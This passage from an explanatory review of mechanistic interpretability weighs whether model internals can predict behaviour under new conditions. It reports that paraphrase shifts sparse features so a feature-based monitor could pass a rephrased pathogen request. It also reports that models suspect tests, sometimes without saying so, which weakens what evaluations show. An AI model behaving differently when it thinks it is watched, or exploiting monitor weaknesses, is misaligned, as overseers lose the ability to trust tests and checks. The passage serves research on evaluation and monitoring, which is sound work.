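| Instruction, new wording | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

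Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. The gap was smaller on familiar inputs, and for exam questions the model's own confidence was a slightly better predictor, at 0.810 against 0.785. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions cover subjects from law to algebra and share only a multiple-choice format, so researchers know very little about the mechanism.

This is the clearest case of a mechanism passing the fair test in a language model, though only for narrow tasks. The method needs a task whose steps somebody can write down, and each change left those steps the same. It also predicts whether an answer is right only after the model has processed the unfamiliar prompt, so it can flag a likely error but not forecast one. Forecasts are possible in some cases. According to Li and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined attention patterns in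 a model that was counting, proposed a specific way it should fail, and built an input to test that proposal.

### How far this reaches in large models

In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed predicting behaviour in unseen situations among the goals of mechanistic interpretability, and wrote that the field still had a long way to go. Surveys from 2026 are no more confident. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that fully understanding a network might allow such predictions, but calls detecting failures to generalise a significant challenge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro write that the method's main limitation is poor performance when the data shift.

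Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second, simpler network to reproduce the activations as a short list of features with readable labels, and read the features instead. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether these features stay the same when only the wording changes. In its main example, a request about growing a pathogen activates features about pathogens. After a small paraphrase, the strongest features are about workplace culture, and a monitor that relied on the features would let the request through.

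Ladner and Althoff searched for the most disruptive rewordings in five families of open models and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replacing one word with a synonym left on average about 11 of the 20 in place, and rewriting the whole sentence left about 5. In Google's Gemma 2, with one of the two types of feature, the figures were about 17 and 14. Some of this change reflects a change in the model itself, because GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21 per cent of the one-word substitutions. But the simpler networks reproduced the model's later layers less accurately, and Ladner and Althoff doubt that features from those layers mean much.

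A competition is now testing prediction on much stronger models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) starts from olympiad-level mathematics problems that a model has answered correctly. Entrants use the model's internals to predict whether it will still be right when the organisers alter the problem, for example by changing its numbers. Before the competition opened, the organisers tried two simple methods on one 8-billion-weight model. A classifier using the activations at the end of the problem was right 58 per cent of the time, and one using signs of uncertainty during the model's reasoning was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The sample was small, so the ranking of the two methods could change.

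### When deployment differs from every test

Most of what developers know about their models' behaviour comes from tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this approach behavioural interpretability, which treats the model as a black box and studies its outputs on a finite set of inputs. This produces a correlative model of the network, which extrapolates to real use only if real use resembles the tests.

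If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 tests, and real requests come from the same mix as the tests, its rate of harmful behaviour is probably below 0.3 per cent, because a rate that high would show up at least once in 95 per cent of such test runs. The calculation fails if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. All the data come from tests, so they contain little information about how the model behaves when its input doesn't look like one, just as a map of where trees grow today contains little information about how they would respond to a change in carbon dioxide.

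According to Help Net Security, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, and that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model can also suspect a test without saying so in its text. Anthropic had already described the rates of such suspicion in an earlier model, Mythos 5, as significant and "not always verbalized".

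Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores out of 10 how strongly the internal evidence links awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

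cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Comparing transcripts with high and low scores would give only a correlation, because the tests that look most artificial may differ in other ways too. A better experiment would change the model's internal representation of being tested and leave everything else alone. That requires researchers to find the representation reliably, and the results of Ladner and Althoff show how easily a reading of features can change with the wording.

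### Whether fuller models are possible

Progress in explaining networks and progress in predicting their behaviour may go together. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter proofs of the same length. Huang and colleagues found that they could usually predict a model's mistakes better when they could locate a step of its algorithm more accurately, though this stopped holding once the location was almost perfect. Better tools may also help. When Ladner and Althoff retrained a feature-reading network to withstand rewording, the largest error they could not rule out fell by about 90 per cent, but they could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

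Sceptics can point to how hard it is to explain even tiny networks. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors inside a network fail to build up. If so, researchers could not find a compact proof no matter how well they understood the main algorithm. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees. Such estimates would be enough for many uses, but a developer who worries about rare and dangerous behaviour needs to know about the worst case. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their parenthesis networks, where even simple models were hard to explain in clean causal terms.

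The two sides may be arguing about different networks. A language model may contain some computations as regular as modular addition, comparable to the effect of carbon dioxide in a climate model, and others that are large collections of exceptions. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes designing networks so that researchers can state precise claims about their circuits and have a computer either prove them or find a counterexample. These claims cover single circuits over a declared range of inputs, and the paper explicitly excludes verifying whole language models.
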